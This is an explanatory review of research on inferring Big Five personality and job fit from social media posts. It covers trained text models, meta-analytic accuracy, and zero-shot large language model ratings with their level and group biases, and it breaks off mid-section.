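# Predicting personality and occupational fit from social media text: the evidence and its limits

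## What is predicted and how accuracy is measured

Personality prediction from social media text uses software to estimate a person's psychological traits from their online posts. Computer scientists published early studies around 2011, with samples as small as 50 Twitter users, and later researchers extended the method to tens of thousands of people. The method is appealing because posts are plentiful and cheap to collect, and the estimates might help job seekers find work that suits them and employers identify applicants who will do well. *Social media-predicted personality traits and values can help match people* (Kern, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for 128,279 Twitter users and proposes the method as an aid to career guidance. Companies sell similar estimates to employers. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey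 and colleagues, 2022) examines two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which produce a personality profile from an applicant's résumé or social media profile.

Whether posts can show what a person is like is a separate question from whether they can show which work would suit that person. Good evidence on one may not answer the other.

### Traits, values and occupational fit

Personality traits are ways of thinking, feeling and behaving that are fairly consistent across situations. Most research in this area uses the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness (orderliness and persistence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Some researchers reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, so a person has a position on all five rather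 than belonging to a type.

Values describe what a person wants, while traits describe how the person usually behaves. The scheme most often used in this research comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) defines values as beliefs about desirable goals, which people rank by importance. The theory arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. An action that serves one value tends to frustrate the values opposite it. The two main oppositions are between openness to change and conservation (order, self-restriction, keeping things as they were), and between self-enhancement and concern for others. Two equally conscientious people may therefore want different jobs if one prizes security and the other excitement. Kern and colleagues used five value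 scores alongside the Big Five.

Occupational fit is the match between a person and an occupation. In the best-known theory of fit, by the American psychologist John Holland, most people resemble a mixture of six types: Realistic (practical work with things), Investigative (research), Artistic, Social (helping and teaching), Enterprising (leading and selling) and Conventional (orderly office work). The same six labels describe work environments, so a counsellor can compare a person with a workplace. Holland called a close match congruence and expected it to lead to satisfaction, good performance and staying in the job.

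Half a century of research gives that expectation limited support. Nauta (2010), in *The Development, Evolution, and Status of Holland's Theory of Vocational Personalities*, finds considerable evidence for the six types but only modest predictive power for congruence. In 1985, Holland added an "other things being equal" clause to allow for age, gender, social class and other factors that narrow the range of careers a person considers. The University of Houston's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, which describes research co-led by Chelsea Song and a colleague named Hoff, reports that people more interested in their jobs were only slightly more satisfied, and that interest seemed to matter more for performance and pay. Anyone who promises to find a person's "ideal job" should therefore say which of these outcomes they mean.

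### From posts to a decision

A recruiter might run an applicant's last two hundred posts through a program that returns a high score for conscientiousness, then shortlist her because the recruiter believes conscientious people make good accountants. This decision is sound only if the score reflects how conscientious she really is, and if conscientious people do better at accounting than others by a worthwhile margin. The rule for choosing whom to interview based on these scores must also give the same result for the same evidence and treat different groups of applicants fairly.

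Rhea and colleagues list similar assumptions behind any personality test used in hiring: the traits are meaningful, the test measures them, and the results predict job performance. They point out that software that infers personality relies on the same assumptions about measurement and prediction as a paper questionnaire. Different kinds of study test different assumptions.

| Step in the reasoning | Comparison that tests it |
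|---|---|
| From posts to a trait score | Text-based trait scores against the same people's questionnaire scores |
| From a trait to an occupation | Questionnaire scores of people in different occupations |
| From a trait to performance | Questionnaire scores against supervisors' ratings or other job outcomes |
| From posts straight to an occupation | The software's guess against the job the person already holds |
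| From posts straight to performance | Scores or ratings of applicants' profiles against their later work |
| From a score to a decision | Scores for the same applicant when irrelevant details change; pass rates of different groups |

Studies that predict people's current occupations are the easiest to mistake for evidence about fit, because they don't measure whether people like their work or do it well. If the software labels an unhappy teacher "teacher", the prediction counts as correct. Accurate predictions show that teachers write in recognisable ways.

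### Correlation, reliability and validity

The result of most of these comparisons is a correlation, written r. To compute it, researchers express each person's two scores as distances from the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products across everyone. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight-line relation, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For example, height and weight correlate at about .44 among American adults, according to figures that Funder and Ozer collected in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019).

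Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If people fill in a good personality questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about .90. Mõttus (2022) explains in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* that, at this correlation, 74% of people fall in the same third of the trait (low, medium or high) both times. Rhea and colleagues cite a common textbook standard under which a reliability of .80 is enough for comparing groups, while decisions about individuals need at least .90 and preferably .95.

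A score can be reliable without measuring the trait it is meant to measure. In *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019) mention a correlation of .18, from the early small studies, between neuroticism and the number of letters in a person's surname. They suspect it is a fluke. Surname length is highly repeatable as a measurement, but it is not a plausible measure of neuroticism.

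Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same trait. Two neuroticism questionnaires correlate at about .70. Self-ratings correlate at about .50 with ratings by someone who knows the person well. Text-based Big Five scores typically correlate at .3 to .4 with questionnaire scores.

Criterion validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome that matters. The standard example is the correlation of about .25 between conscientiousness, as measured by questionnaire, and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Mõttus calculates that, at that correlation, an applicant in the top third for conscientiousness has a 44% chance of being in the top third for performance, compared with 33% for an applicant picked at random.

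Good convergent validity does not guarantee criterion validity. Suppose a text-based score correlates at .40 with questionnaire conscientiousness, which in turn correlates at .25 with job performance. If the text carries no other information about performance, the text-based score will correlate with performance at only .40 × .25, or .10. The actual correlation could be higher, because posts may reveal other things that bear on the job, but it could also be lower, or even negative. Researchers can therefore learn how well posts predict performance only by collecting posts and performance data from the same people.

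Some studies report other measures of accuracy, which need a baseline to be interpreted. Kern and colleagues report that software picked the right occupation out of ten equally common ones over 70% of the time, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Average error is harder to judge. Kern and colleagues took their scores from a commercial IBM service, for which IBM estimated an average error of 12% on the Big Five against questionnaires. If trait scores on a 100-point scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a program that gave every person the average score would also be off by about 12 points on average. A correlation would show that such a program cannot tell people apart.

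### Self-report as the standard

Nearly all of this research treats people's own questionnaire answers as the correct values to predict. One reason is convenience, since researchers can place a questionnaire inside a social media platform and link the answers to the profile. The myPersonality application on Facebook did this between 2007 and 2012. Nearly 7.5 million people completed at least one of its tests, and about 30% of its participants agreed to share profile data. Researchers also have some reason to trust the questionnaires, because scores are stable over weeks, agree fairly well with friends' reports, and have known relations to outcomes such as job performance.

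Self-report questionnaires also have well-known faults. One is the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them, so a quiet person with even quieter friends may claim to be outgoing. If accountants compare themselves with other accountants, questionnaires could understate a real difference between accountants and everyone else. Bleidorn and Hopwood describe a study of couples and friends in which self-reported traits hardly matched within pairs (all correlations were below .15), while scores from Facebook likes and language matched better, at .20 to .47 for couples. The researchers took this as a sign that digital traces avoid the reference-group effect. They may be right, but friends and partners also share events, places and jokes, which alone would make their pages look alike.

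Job applicants have a further reason to slant their answers in their own favor, since they want the job. Training a program on the candid answers of research volunteers does not remove this problem, because applicants can also edit their posts to make a better impression.

Using questionnaires both to build a model and to grade it creates a deeper problem. Researchers tune the model to reproduce questionnaire scores, so it can also reproduce the questionnaire's distortions. A high correlation will not reveal those distortions or show what the model is measuring. Bleidorn and Hopwood warn that text-based scores may partly reflect interests, motives or attitudes that merely accompany a trait. That is a defect if a psychologist wants to measure extraversion, but it might help a career adviser, because Holland's theory is largely about interests. The score would then need to be renamed and tested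 as a measure of interests.

Random error in the questionnaire cannot explain most of the inaccuracy of text-based scores. With a questionnaire reliability of .90, even a perfect measure of the trait could correlate with the questionnaire at no more than about .95, the square root of .90. Text-based scores fall far below that limit.

### What r = .30 means for one person

Suppose a text-based extraversion score correlates with the questionnaire score at .30. Researchers often square the correlation (.30 × .30 = .09) and say that the text-based score accounts for 9% of the variance, which is the average squared distance of people's questionnaire scores from the mean. Funder and Ozer argue that squaring is misleading. In their example, someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime contributes twice as much to the total payoff as the nickel does, and its correlation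 with that payoff is twice as high (.89 against .45). Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime look four times as important as the nickel.

A more direct question is how often the text and the questionnaire put a person in the same half of the population. If both scores follow bell curves and are jointly normal, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from simple geometry. A person's questionnaire score, in standard deviations from the mean, equals r times the text-based score plus an independent random part. Plot the text-based score on one axis and the random part on the other, and people scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. "Above average on the text" is then one half of the circle, and "above average on the questionnaire" is another half, turned by the angle whose cosine is r. For r = .30 that angle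 is about 72.5 degrees. The two halves overlap across 107.5 degrees, where both scores are above average, and an equal wedge on the opposite side holds the people who are below average on both. Together the wedges cover 215 of the 360 degrees, which is 60%.

If the software places 100 people in the upper or lower half for extraversion, about 60 of the placements will agree with the questionnaire, compared with 50 by guessing. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, gives a second interpretation of the 60%. If two people are picked at random, it is the chance that the one with the higher text-based score also has the higher questionnaire score. Readers may also see 65% given for the same correlation, from a popular display that adds half of r to 50%. Funder and Ozer note that this figure is too high for scores on a continuous scale, and their corrected rule of thumb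 also gives 60%.

Predictions of exact scores are even less precise. If a woman's text-based score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people, the best estimate of her questionnaire score is only .30 standard deviations above average, around the 62nd percentile. About 95% of people with her text-based score would fall between the 6th and 98th percentiles on the questionnaire. A score near the average is even less informative. Mõttus finds that at r = .25, someone in the middle third on one measure has a 34.3% probability of being in the middle third on the other, compared with 33.3% by chance. Similarly, Gardner and Neufeld conclude in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual* that raising a correlation from .10 to .50 improves prediction rather little for the middle 80% of the population.

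### The same correlation over thousands of people

Funder and Ozer nonetheless call .30 a large effect by the standards of psychology, where the average published correlation is about .20. Their reason is mostly that effects accumulate. One study they cite found a correlation of .09 between extraversion and holiday spending, which is useless for predicting what a given customer will buy but can add up across the many customers a department store serves in December.

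Text-based scores are more accurate for group averages than for individuals because random errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people are drawn from the upper half of the text-based extraversion scores and 1,000 from the lower half. At r = .30, the mean questionnaire scores of the two groups will differ by almost half a standard deviation, about eleven times the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The software puts 40 in every 100 people in the wrong half, but it will almost never get the order of the two groups wrong. Researchers can therefore use these scores to compare large groups, even though the scores are too inaccurate to judge one person. Averaging does not remove systematic error, however. If the software wrongly scores a regional dialect as low in agreeableness, adding a million more posts from that region will not correct the error.

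Selecting applicants by personality score can benefit an employer while excluding many people who would have done the job well. Mõttus works through the case of an employer who keeps only the top third of applicants on conscientiousness, using a questionnaire that correlates .25 with performance. The share of poor performers among those kept falls from 33% to 24%, a real gain for a firm that hires hundreds. But the same rule rejects 56% of the applicants who would have been high performers.

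## Trained models tested against personality questionnaires

Most text-based trait scores come from models trained on the online posts and questionnaire answers of the same people. Researchers test a model by correlating its scores for people outside the training data with those people's questionnaire scores. These correlations have mostly stayed between .2 and .4 for more than a decade, even though the methods have become far more elaborate.

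### How researchers train and test a model

In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, H. Andrew Schwartz, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) studied Facebook users who had taken a Big Five questionnaire through the myPersonality application. Their sample included nearly 75,000 people who had each written at least 1,000 words of status updates in English, with an average of 4,129 words across 206 updates.

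Software first turned each person's updates into a list of numbers, which researchers call features. One feature might be the share of a person's words that are "party". A regression then gave each feature a weight, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the questionnaire score:

predicted extraversion = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. With thousands of features, this produces weights that fit accidents in the data. If a few very outgoing volunteers happen to mention Tulsa, "Tulsa" gets a large positive weight, and the model will then overrate the next quiet person from Oklahoma. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimises

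Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣb²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. To choose λ, they fitted the model to 90% of the training data with various values of λ and compared the results on the other 10%. They applied the finished model to the quarter of participants held back from the start only after choosing λ.

Testing a model on the people it was trained on can make it look far more accurate than it is. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists the accuracy of models from 23 Facebook studies. Markovikj and colleagues, with 250 participants and no held-out test, reported correlations of .59 to .71. Schwartz and colleagues tested their model on about 18,000 people who were not in its training data and got .31 to .42. The smaller study also used demographic data and activity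 counts, but much of its advantage probably comes from the lack of a held-out test.

### Counting words by category

The oldest of the common methods relies on a dictionary. To build the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), its developers had human judges sort common words into categories. The 2007 version has 64 categories, ranging from articles and past-tense verbs to family, anger and the body. If a person writes 600 words and 12 are in the anger category, that person scores 2% for anger.

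In 2010, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni compared LIWC categories with the Big Five scores of 694 bloggers, according to *Am I who I say I am?*, a later study of Facebook users. Yarkoni also looked at single words in 406 of the blogs and found links to personality that LIWC would have missed. For example, agreeable bloggers wrote "hug" more often, but LIWC has no category for physical affection. Most words are rare, though, and with so few blogs, only 13 words correlated significantly with conscientiousness.

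Schwartz and colleagues ran LIWC on their much larger Facebook sample. People who used more anger words tended to be less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic. People who used more articles ("a", "the"), and so probably more nouns, tended to be more open. Most correlations had the same sign as in Yarkoni's blogs, but about half of those for openness were reversed.

A fixed dictionary also ignores context. "Crude" is negative in a student's essay but neutral in a report on oil prices. LIWC is still useful when a sample is small or a researcher has a particular theory to test, because testing 64 categories produces fewer chance findings than testing 20,000 words.

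### Words, phrases and topics

Schwartz and colleagues used what they call an open-vocabulary approach, which draws its features from the participants' own writing. They took every word and every two- or three-word phrase that at least 1% of participants used. They kept a phrase only if its words appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This left 24,530 words and phrases.

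The model inputs also included 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same messages. A statistical procedure called latent Dirichlet allocation found the groups without using any information about personality. One group consisted of the days of the week. Each word a person uses adds to their score on a topic by an amount equal to how often they use the word times the probability that the word belongs to the topic.

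Many of the resulting links match common ideas about the traits:

| Trait | More common among high scorers | More common among low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | "party", "love you", "ladies" | "computer", "reading", "anime" |
| Neuroticism | "sick of", "depressed", "hate" | "blessed", "beach", "team" |
| Openness | "music", "universe", "soul" | "2day", "ur", "every 1" |

Phrases helped because "sick of" is a clearer sign of neuroticism than "sick", which may only mean that someone has a cold. The researchers were surprised that many of the words linked to emotional stability refer to sports, holidays and church. This could mean that an active social life makes people more stable, but it could equally mean that stable people go out more.

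Finding such links takes large samples. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words that differ between men and women in random samples of their data, they found none with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000. The early personality studies, with samples of about 50, had little chance of finding real associations between traits and single words.

In the held-out group, predictions based on words, phrases and topics had an average correlation of .35 with questionnaire scores across the five traits, compared with .26 for predictions based on LIWC. Adding LIWC to these open-vocabulary features made no difference. Gregory Park and colleagues developed the method further in 2015. Marengo and Montag list the 2015 model's average correlation as .38 in 4,824 held-out Facebook users.

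### Averaged word vectors

Four years after Schwartz's study, Arnoux, Xu and colleagues at IBM (2017) tried to predict personality from less text in *25 Tweets to Know You*. They represented each word by an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that an earlier project had derived from two billion tweets. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "puppy" and "dog", have similar embeddings. A model can therefore use a word that none of its training participants wrote, provided they wrote similar words. Arnoux and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the words in a person's tweets into a single list of 200 numbers. Averaging discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same list.

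In place of ridge regression they used Gaussian processes, which predict a new person's score from the scores of similar people in the training data:

predicted score = k(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

In this formula, y holds the training participants' questionnaire scores, K the similarity between each pair of them, and k the new person's similarity to each of them. The σ² term (I is the identity matrix) allows for random noise in the scores, so the prediction does not follow any one person's score too closely. If the new person resembles nobody in the training data, the prediction falls back towards the average.

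Arnoux and colleagues studied 1,323 Twitter users who had each answered a 50-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 tweets of their own. They divided the users into ten groups and, for each group, tested a model trained on the other nine. They also tested the two older methods on the same people. The table compares these results with those from Facebook.

| Study and features | Open. | Consc. | Extrav. | Agree. | Neurot. | Mean |
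|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, Facebook: LIWC | .29 | .29 | .27 | .25 | .21 | .26 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Facebook: words, phrases, topics | .42 | .35 | .38 | .31 | .31 | .35 |
| Park and colleagues, Facebook: language | .43 | .37 | .42 | .35 | .35 | .38 |
| Arnoux and colleagues, Twitter: LIWC | .26 | .27 | .13 | .25 | .28 | .24 |
| Arnoux and colleagues, Twitter: words and phrases | .26 | .28 | .18 | .21 | .35 | .26 |
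| Arnoux and colleagues, Twitter: embeddings with Gaussian processes | .37 | .33 | .25 | .29 | .42 | .33 |

IBM's method, which combines word embeddings with Gaussian processes, beat the older ones on every trait, with correlations from .25 for extraversion to .42 for neuroticism. Both parts contributed, since embeddings with ridge regression averaged only .27, as did LIWC with Gaussian processes. Gaussian processes averaged just .12 with word and phrase counts, because two people can express the same thing without sharing a phrase, and the method then treats them as dissimilar.

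Arnoux and colleagues tested how much text the models need by training them on all the tweets and then giving them only 10 to 200 tweets from each test participant, with 20 random subsets per person. With 200 tweets, the new method's correlation was 37% higher than the next best. With 25, it was as accurate as the older methods with 200. The word "know" in the paper's title overstates this result, because the best older method reached a correlation of only .26 on the same data even with every tweet. Among the older methods, LIWC did better below about 75 tweets and phrase counts did better above that, because a short text seldom contains any given phrase, whereas LIWC covers 62% of the words people write. The embeddings cover 92%.

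The 25-tweet result came from people who had posted hundreds of times, and occasional users may write differently. Arnoux and colleagues therefore recruited another 55 people with no minimum number of tweets, who had 28 on average. For this group, the new method's average error was 25% smaller than that of phrase counts and 11% smaller than that of LIWC. The paper gives no correlation for the group, so it is unclear how well the method distinguished between its members. IBM nevertheless offered the method as an online service, and Kern and colleagues later took their trait scores from an IBM service of this kind.

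### Averages over many studies

A single study's result may be partly due to chance in its sample, so several teams have pooled results across studies. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) reports average correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. The analysis included both studies that correlated traits with a single indicator, such as the number of friends, and studies that used full prediction models.

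Marengo and Montag restricted their update to prediction models built on Facebook data. The average correlation across 23 studies was .34, with a 95% confidence interval from .26 to .43 (the journal's online abstract rounds the average to .33). Extraversion had the highest correlation, at .39, and agreeableness the lowest, at .28. Models were more accurate when they combined several kinds of data, such as posts, likes and pictures, and when they included age, gender and other demographic data.

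Seventeen of these 23 studies used the myPersonality data, so they are not fully independent. Their agreement partly reflects different teams getting similar results from the same Facebook users. The results still varied widely, and 89% of the variation was between studies rather than between traits within a study. A team's methods seem to matter more than which trait it tries to predict.

Marengo and Montag conclude that such predictions "cannot be used for assessment purposes at the individual level", though they may be suitable for comparing groups. They judge the predictions against the agreement between two short Big Five questionnaires, which is about .75.

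The largest of these reviews, *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), pools 534 correlations from 42 studies of computer prediction and finds an average of .30. It also pools studies in which human judges rated people's personalities, covering 24,124 people in 30 samples. The judges' ratings correlated with self-reports at .38 for neuroticism and up to .57 for openness.

These figures do not show that people judge personality better than software does, because the two averages come from separate sets of studies, with different people to be judged and different material to judge them by. A human judge may have photographs or a whole profile to go on, while many of the models had only word counts. If a study averages the ratings of several judges, their individual errors partly cancel, which raises the correlation. The computer studies include smartphone records and videos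 as well as posts. Marengo and Montag cite a 2015 study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell that compared human and computer judgements of the same people and found that predictions from Facebook likes were more accurate than the judgements of friends and relatives. Because likes are not text, that result does not settle how a person and a program would compare on the same posts.

### Accuracies of 90%

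Some studies that sort people into classes on each trait report much more impressive numbers. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) lists accuracies of 82%, 85% and, for one neural network, 89% to 94%. These are percentages of correct classifications, so comparing them with correlations requires converting one into the other.

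If a model sorts people into the upper and lower halves of the population on a trait, the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π converts its correlation with questionnaire scores into the share of people it classifies correctly. A correlation of .35 corresponds to 61% correct. To get 89% to 94% correct, a model would need a correlation of .94 to .98. Yet people who retake a good questionnaire two weeks later score in the same half only about 86% of the time, and a model cannot plausibly predict questionnaire results more accurately than a retest does.

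Other features of a study can produce such figures. If 80% of participants fall into the "high" class, a program that always answers "high" is right 80% of the time. Schwartz and colleagues point out that some researchers also leave out everyone with a middling score. With a correlation of .35, leaving out the middle half of the questionnaire scores raises accuracy from 61% to about 68% without any improvement in the model. Such a test has little bearing on real use, because nobody knows in advance who has a middling score.

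### Newer data from Reddit and Facebook

Later researchers have looked for data beyond myPersonality. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, built PANDORA, a collection of 17 million comments from Reddit, a site of discussion forums whose users mostly write under pseudonyms. The comments come from more than 10,000 people who had mentioned their results on a personality test. Most gave a type from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that academic psychologists generally regard as weak, and only about a tenth as many gave Big Five scores.

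Models trained on PANDORA predicted the Big Five with correlations between .2 and .4, no better than the Facebook models of 2013. Extraversion was the easiest trait to predict in PANDORA but the hardest in the IBM study of Twitter, while Schwartz and colleagues did best on openness on Facebook. The ranking of traits by predictability seems to vary across platforms.

People also express the same trait differently on different platforms. *PsychAdapter* describes a language model that generates text in the style of people with given trait scores. The version trained on tweets produced coarse text for disagreeable people, while the version trained on blogs produced polite text. A model that relies on swearing to detect low agreeableness may therefore work on one site and fail on another.

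Other researchers have studied the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. In *Comparing machine learning methods for predicting dark triad personality traits* (*Journal of Research in Personality*, 2026), Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues compared seven kinds of model, using questionnaire answers and the 15 most recent Facebook updates from each of 266 people. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best for all three traits, according to StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026).

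The headline claims much more than the study can support. The researchers measured average error, which can be used to rank the seven models but not to tell whether even the best one is accurate. The models' 144 features also included each person's age and gender, which mattered more for predicting Machiavellianism than anything the person had written.

Formulas not fitted to questionnaire data do worse. Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, collected nearly 57,000 comments from 114 Reddit users who had also answered a questionnaire on dark traits. They applied formulas that two other researchers had built by hand from LIWC categories. Scores from these formulas had correlated with posting fake reviews, but PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* reports that they had no significant association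 with the questionnaire scores. With 114 people, a correlation below about .18 would not have been significant, so a weak link remains possible. The formulas may detect something about fake reviewers without measuring the traits they are named after.

### Why accuracy levels off

Psychologists have long observed that correlations between a person's behaviour and their personality scores seldom exceed .3 to .4. Azucar and colleagues note that social media predictions fit this "correlational upper-limit". The phrase describes past results but does not explain them. Some models have exceeded the limit, including the one based on likes, which reached .51 for openness.

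Random error accounts for part of the gap, and text-based scores contain more of it than questionnaires do. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, cite Park's finding that text-based scores from consecutive six-month periods correlate at .62 for neuroticism and .74 for openness. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of random error:

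corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of text score × reliability of questionnaire)

For openness, Park's observed correlation of .43 and a questionnaire reliability of .90 give a corrected correlation of .43/√(.74 × .90), or .53. For neuroticism, the corrected correlation is .47. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because people also change a little in six months and the correction treats that change as error. So even without random error, text and questionnaire would agree only moderately, which means that much of what a text-based score measures is stable but is not the trait.

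A shortage of text is a more serious problem for ordinary users. Researchers commonly require 1,000 words per person. Arnoux and colleagues cite an average of 22 posts per Twitter user, or about 330 words at roughly 15 words a tweet. But more text helps only up to a point. Participants in the IBM study had written an average of 1,020 tweets, or some 15,000 words, and the correlation was still only .33.

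Some parts of personality hardly show in posts. Kulkarni and colleagues found that language best predicted answers to questionnaire items about ideas and vocabulary, such as "Have a rich vocabulary" (.22), which a reader can judge directly from someone's writing. The worst predicted item was "Waste my time" (.09), and "Find it difficult to get down to work" (.14) was also near the bottom. Both items measure conscientiousness, the trait with the best-known link to job performance. People who put off work rarely say so in their posts, and those who do may be joking.

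Gjurković adds that a remark in a post usually relates to one component of a trait rather than the whole trait. A comment about feeling hopeless is evidence of low mood, which is one component of neuroticism, but it reveals little about impulsiveness, another component. He therefore developed SIMPA, a method that searches a person's comments for statements close in meaning to items from established questionnaires. It adds up the matches for each component and each trait, and a reader can check which statements led to a score. If it finds too few relevant statements for a trait, it gives no score for that trait. Most other models score everybody on all five traits, including people whose posts contain almost no evidence.

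Age and gender are much easier to detect in language than personality is. Schwartz and colleagues identified gender correctly for 91.9% of people and predicted age with a correlation of .84. In PANDORA, gender accuracy was over 90% and the correlation for age was up to .7. If older participants in a sample are more conscientious on average, part of a model's correlation with conscientiousness can come from detecting age. That part of the accuracy disappears when an employer compares applicants of the same age. Gjurković gives the example of young people's slang and short sentences, which a model may wrongly classify as signs of a lack of conscientiousness.

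### Traits derived from the language itself

Researchers can search language directly for stable information that the Big Five may not capture. Kulkarni and colleagues applied factor analysis, the statistical method psychologists had used to arrive at the Big Five, to the Facebook updates of 49,139 Americans. The method identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that explain why some words tend to occur together in the same people's writing. The researchers chose five factors to allow a fair comparison with the five questionnaire traits. One factor separated people who like abstract discussion from those who don't. Another reflected a teenager's way of writing, and a third was marked by swearing and correlated with low conscientiousness.

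The researchers then predicted several outcomes from the language factors and from Big Five questionnaire scores:

| Outcome | Language factors (r) | Big Five questionnaire (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | .36 | .04 |
| IQ test score | .36 | .18 |
| Number of Facebook friends | .13 | .18 |
| Satisfaction with life | .17 | .49 |
| Depression questionnaire | .29 | .41 |

The language factors predicted income and IQ much better than the Big Five did. Much of their advantage on income comes from age and gender, since teenagers earn little and their writing reflects their age. Age and gender alone predicted income at .28. Adding the language factors raised this to .38, a substantial improvement, while adding the Big Five brought none.

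The personality questionnaire had its own advantage in predicting the last two outcomes, because both were also measured by questionnaire. Someone inclined to describe themselves in gloomy terms will do so on all three questionnaires.

Four of the five language factors were fairly stable from one six-month period to the next. The exception had words such as "paste" and "repost" at one end and "tomorrow" and "sleep" at the other. Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that it mostly identified people who had recently joined Facebook.

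## Large language models tested against personality questionnaires

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can rate a person's personality without learning from anyone's questionnaire answers. Developers train these models to predict the next word across large amounts of text, and in doing so they learn which remarks people associate with being outgoing, anxious or disorganised. A user can paste in a stranger's posts, ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits and get the results within seconds. Researchers call this a zero-shot rating because the request includes no examples of posts with their correct scores. In two tests with at least 1,000 Facebook users each, zero-shot ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at .13 to .33, somewhat lower than the correlations for the trained models of a decade earlier.

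The biggest change is in who can produce a personality score. Schwartz and colleagues needed posts and questionnaire answers from nearly 75,000 people to build and test their model, while a recruiter with a chatbot needs only the applicant's posts. Anyone who trains a model on questionnaire scores can hold some of them back and measure how often the model is wrong. The recruiter has no scores to check the chatbot's ratings against, and can't spot the wrong ratings by eye because they look as precise as the others.

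### The first large test

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They randomly selected 1,000 adults from myPersonality users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. Each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, were too long for one request, so they split them into ten chunks of 20. They asked the model to rate each chunk from 1 to 5 on the five traits, replying with numbers only, and averaged the ten ratings for each trait. They ran the procedure three times and averaged the results.

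GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .27 on average, and GPT-4's at .31. GPT-4 did better on all five traits, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both models were least accurate on conscientiousness, at .22 and .26. The ratings were more accurate when the models had more updates to read, but they reached much of their final accuracy with the first 20.

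The three rounds of ratings agreed closely, with correlations of .73 to .96. Repeating the ratings therefore does little to improve accuracy, because most of the error stays the same each time.

Peters and Matz also had ratings of 68 of the 1,000 people from Facebook friends, who used a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at .30 on average, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are about as accurate as human observers. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because a correlation of .30 on one trait among 68 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .07 to .50. The friends' average correlation was also below the .50 usual for people who know someone well. On conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the self-reports, so friends and models may share some mistaken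 impressions.

### Errors in level and errors in ranking

A correlation shows whether a model puts people in the right order, but not whether its scores are at the right level. Suppose three people score 3, 4 and 5 on a questionnaire and a model gives them 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every rating is two points too low. The mean squared error combines the error in level with the errors that remain once the level is right:

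mean squared error = (mean rating − mean questionnaire score)² + variance of the individual differences

The squared gap between the two means is the error in level, and it has no effect on the correlation.

Both models tested by Peters and Matz rated people too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. GPT-4 also rated extraversion too high, while GPT-3.5 rated it too low. Regression models trained on questionnaire scores largely avoid this problem because the constant b₀ aligns their average prediction with the training sample's average. Zero-shot ratings have no such adjustment. A recruiter who sees "2.5 out of 5 for conscientiousness" may take it as a warning, even though 2.5 could be the model's typical rating for people who describe themselves as quite conscientious. A researcher can correct the level by subtracting the average gap, but this requires questionnaire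 scores from a similar group and does not improve how the model ranks people.

### Differences between women and men, and between age groups

Level errors can also differ between groups. On the questionnaires, women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. Both models missed the difference in neuroticism and exaggerated the one in agreeableness. Peters and Matz's test statistics imply that the agreeableness difference was about 0.15 standard deviations on the questionnaire and about 0.9 in the models' ratings. Both models also rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although the questionnaires showed no such differences.

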